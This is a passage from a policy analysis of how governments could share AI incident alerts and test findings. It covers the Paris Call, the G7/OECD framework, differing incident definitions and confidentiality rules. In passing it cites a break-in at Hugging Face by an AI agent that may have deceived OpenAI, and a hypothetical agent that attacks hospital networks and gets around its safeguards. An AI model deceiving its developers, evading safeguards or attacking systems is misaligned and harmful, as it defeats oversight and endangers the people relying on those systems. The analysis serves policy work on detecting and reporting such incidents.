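Governments and companies signed the Paris Call at a meeting on AI safety that President Macron hosted in Paris on 9 November 2026. The initial list in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) has six countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK. According to the Canadian page, the declaration was still open to new endorsements, so these three probably joined after the first announcement.

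The Canadian version calls for urgent results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management, and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) adds verification to that list.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed the Paris Call, but Google and Meta did not. The US and China did not sign either, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). The European Commission is on neither government's list, so the AI Office has made no commitment under the declaration, although three member states have.

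The declaration's signatories commit to "information sharing, reporting and early warning systems" and call rapid alerts essential. But they only "recognize the value" of agreeing on how to classify incidents, sharing timely information about serious ones, and exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. The declaration does not name contact points or set a deadline for an alert. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, called the declaration weak.

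That criticism is fair, but parts of the declaration are useful. It includes "precursor signals of serious harm", so governments could share near misses as well as accidents. It also covers warnings between companies, which may be the fastest way to get a vulnerability fixed. The signatories agreed to publish their non-sensitive test findings in a standard format, which could make the institutes' results easier to compare.

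### The G7 reporting framework

In 2023 the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies in which the EU also takes part, agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers under the Hiroshima Process. The OECD, an international organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, launched a reporting framework for the code in February 2025. Developers fill in a questionnaire on how they identify risks, protect their models and handle incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers. Twenty organisations took part in the first round, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

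The AI Office represents the Commission in both the G7 and the OECD, so it can already take part in members' discussions of the framework. But companies' answers are public and describe their general practices, and the framework does not include reports on individual incidents or unreleased models. Its advantages are that the US belongs to the G7 and that companies have experience answering a common set of questions. Members could reuse parts of the questionnaire for a confidential incident form.

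### Who belongs to which group?

The US has also led its own group. In November 2026, officials from ten countries signed the San Francisco Declaration, which aims to prevent the unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive AI technology (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*). The signatories include the UK but not the EU. The table shows how the ten members of the network of institutes are spread across the four groups.

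| Network member | Finnish-Norwegian call, at launch | Paris Call | G7 | San Francisco Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Canada | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| EU | Yes | No | Takes part | No |
| France | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Japan | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kenya | Yes | No | No | No |
| Singapore | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| South Korea | No | No | No | Yes |
| UK | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
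| US | No | No | Yes | Yes |

No group includes all ten, and only the G7 brings together the EU, the UK and the US. The San Francisco Declaration shows that the Trump administration will sign a common text on AI with allies when the aim is to protect American technology. A confidentiality arrangement has a similar aim, so European officials might describe one as a way to protect American technology.

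### The least secure member

A careful authority would share with the whole group only what it was willing to entrust to the least secure member. As an invented example, suppose nine authorities each have a 1% chance of leaking a document in a given year, and a tenth has a 10% chance. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one leak is about 18% with the tenth member and about 9% without it, so one weak member accounts for about half of the risk.

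Public access laws add to the difficulty, because a journalist who cannot obtain a document in London might request it in a country with fewer exemptions. The Commission would therefore have to examine each member's secrecy law, as it would for a two-party arrangement. A common text would save drafting time but would not remove much of this checking.

The group could let senders choose who receives each document. Kenya and Singapore might then both receive a general warning, while only one of them received the technical details. This would limit the risk, but members who often received less than others might doubt that membership was worthwhile.

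### What counts as an incident?

Authorities can share incident reports reliably only if they roughly agree on what to report. Existing definitions would treat the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face quite differently.

| Text | What it covers | Would the break-in count? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Serious harm that has already occurred | Only if the damage was serious, and the exemption for testing might apply |
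| California's SB 53 | Mainly deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm, but also some deception by models | Probably only if the agent deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a greater catastrophic risk |
| OECD definitions | "Incidents" that cause harm and "hazards" that plausibly could | Yes, at least as a hazard |
| Paris Call | Serious cyber and AI control incidents, and precursor signals | Probably |

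Similarly, the Medicare breach in Australia probably falls outside the EU definition but would fit the Paris Call's. Because definitions differ, if the AI Office received no alert from Canada for six months, it could not tell whether nothing had happened or Canadian officials used a narrower definition. Adding up members' figures would also be misleading, since a country with a broad definition would appear to have more dangerous models.

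Changing ten countries' laws to fix this would take years. It would be quicker to agree on a short alert form and a low threshold for sending it. The form could have fields for the date, the type of target, the weakness the agent used, the harm so far and whether the model was in testing. Each government could keep its own legal definition for fines and mandatory reports. The main drawback would be more false alarms, which could lead busy officials to ignore the alerts.

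### Permission to pass information on

Originator control works well between two authorities but becomes slow in a group. Suppose the AI Office sends nine partners a confidential report about an agent that attacks hospital networks. Each partner wants to show the report to its health ministry and cybersecurity agency, so the office could receive 18 requests in a day. If the report contained British findings, the office would have to ask UK AISI about each request.

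Cybersecurity teams have a simple way to reduce these delays. Under the Traffic Light Protocol, the sender decides once, in advance, how far recipients may pass on a message, and labels it with a colour. Red information is for the named recipients only, amber may go to people in their organisations and to clients who need it, green may circulate within the wider security community, and clear may be shared without limit.

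The protocol is a convention, not a secrecy law, so it could not provide the guarantee that Article 78(5) requires, but it could work alongside a confidentiality arrangement. The AI Office might send a green summary for hospitals together with a red annex explaining how the agent got around its safeguards. Writing two versions takes much less time than answering 18 requests.

### A group without the US

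Most leading developers are American, so a group without the US government would lack CAISI's test results and the classified findings of other US agencies. It would also have no agreed way to ask the US government about measures like the June 2026 export controls.

A group without the US would still get a good deal of information about American models through the AI Office and UK AISI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the Paris Call even though the US government did not, so they have accepted in principle that allies should receive alerts. Google and Meta have not signed, although Google reports under the G7 framework.

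The US could still weaken the group from outside. If the White House learned that British test results were reaching the AI Office and several other governments, it might again ask companies to delay British access to new models, as it reportedly did in September. The UK has the most to lose from this, so it has a reason to prefer a group that shares incident warnings and test methods over one that shares test results.

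### The case for and against starting small

The EU could begin with three or four partners, for example the UK, Canada, Japan and South Korea. The members of so small a group can examine one another's secrecy laws in a reasonable time, and their officials can get to know each other. They could write strict rules and then require newcomers to meet them, as securities regulators did with the IOSCO memorandum. If ten members started together, they would be more likely to settle for rules that the least prepared member could accept.

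An even smaller trial may be possible among the eight Nordic and Baltic countries. Norway plans to make the safety of advanced AI its main priority when it chairs their digital cooperation in 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). Six of the eight belong to the EU, so the AI Office would need new arrangements only with Norway and Iceland. The trial could test an alert form, but it would show little about sharing developers' secrets, because none of the leading developers is based in these countries.

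The argument against starting with a small group is that nobody can predict where the next incident will happen. A group of the EU, the UK, Canada, Japan and South Korea would have left out Australia, the victim of the Medicare breach. Poorer countries may need warnings most, since they have fewer experts to detect an intrusion themselves. The Finnish-Norwegian call warns against widening the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits, and several of its signatories would resent a group that kept safety information from them.

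A small group could also make it harder to bring in the US. If the founders required every member to have an AI regulator with power over developers, CAISI and most other testing institutes could not join. American officials might see the group as a way to spread EU regulation and build up their own group instead. The UK could then belong to both groups and have made promises to each that are hard to reconcile.

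These objections apply much more to warnings than to secrets, so it would make sense to offer warnings to every member of the existing network from the start, with a rule that any country whose systems are under attack is warned even if it isn't a member. Confidential documents could stay within the smaller group until others had passed a security review.

The founders could keep membership open to the US by letting each member name a different agency for each kind of information. The US might name CISA for cyber incidents and CAISI for test methods, but no agency for safety documents until Congress gives one the power to demand them.
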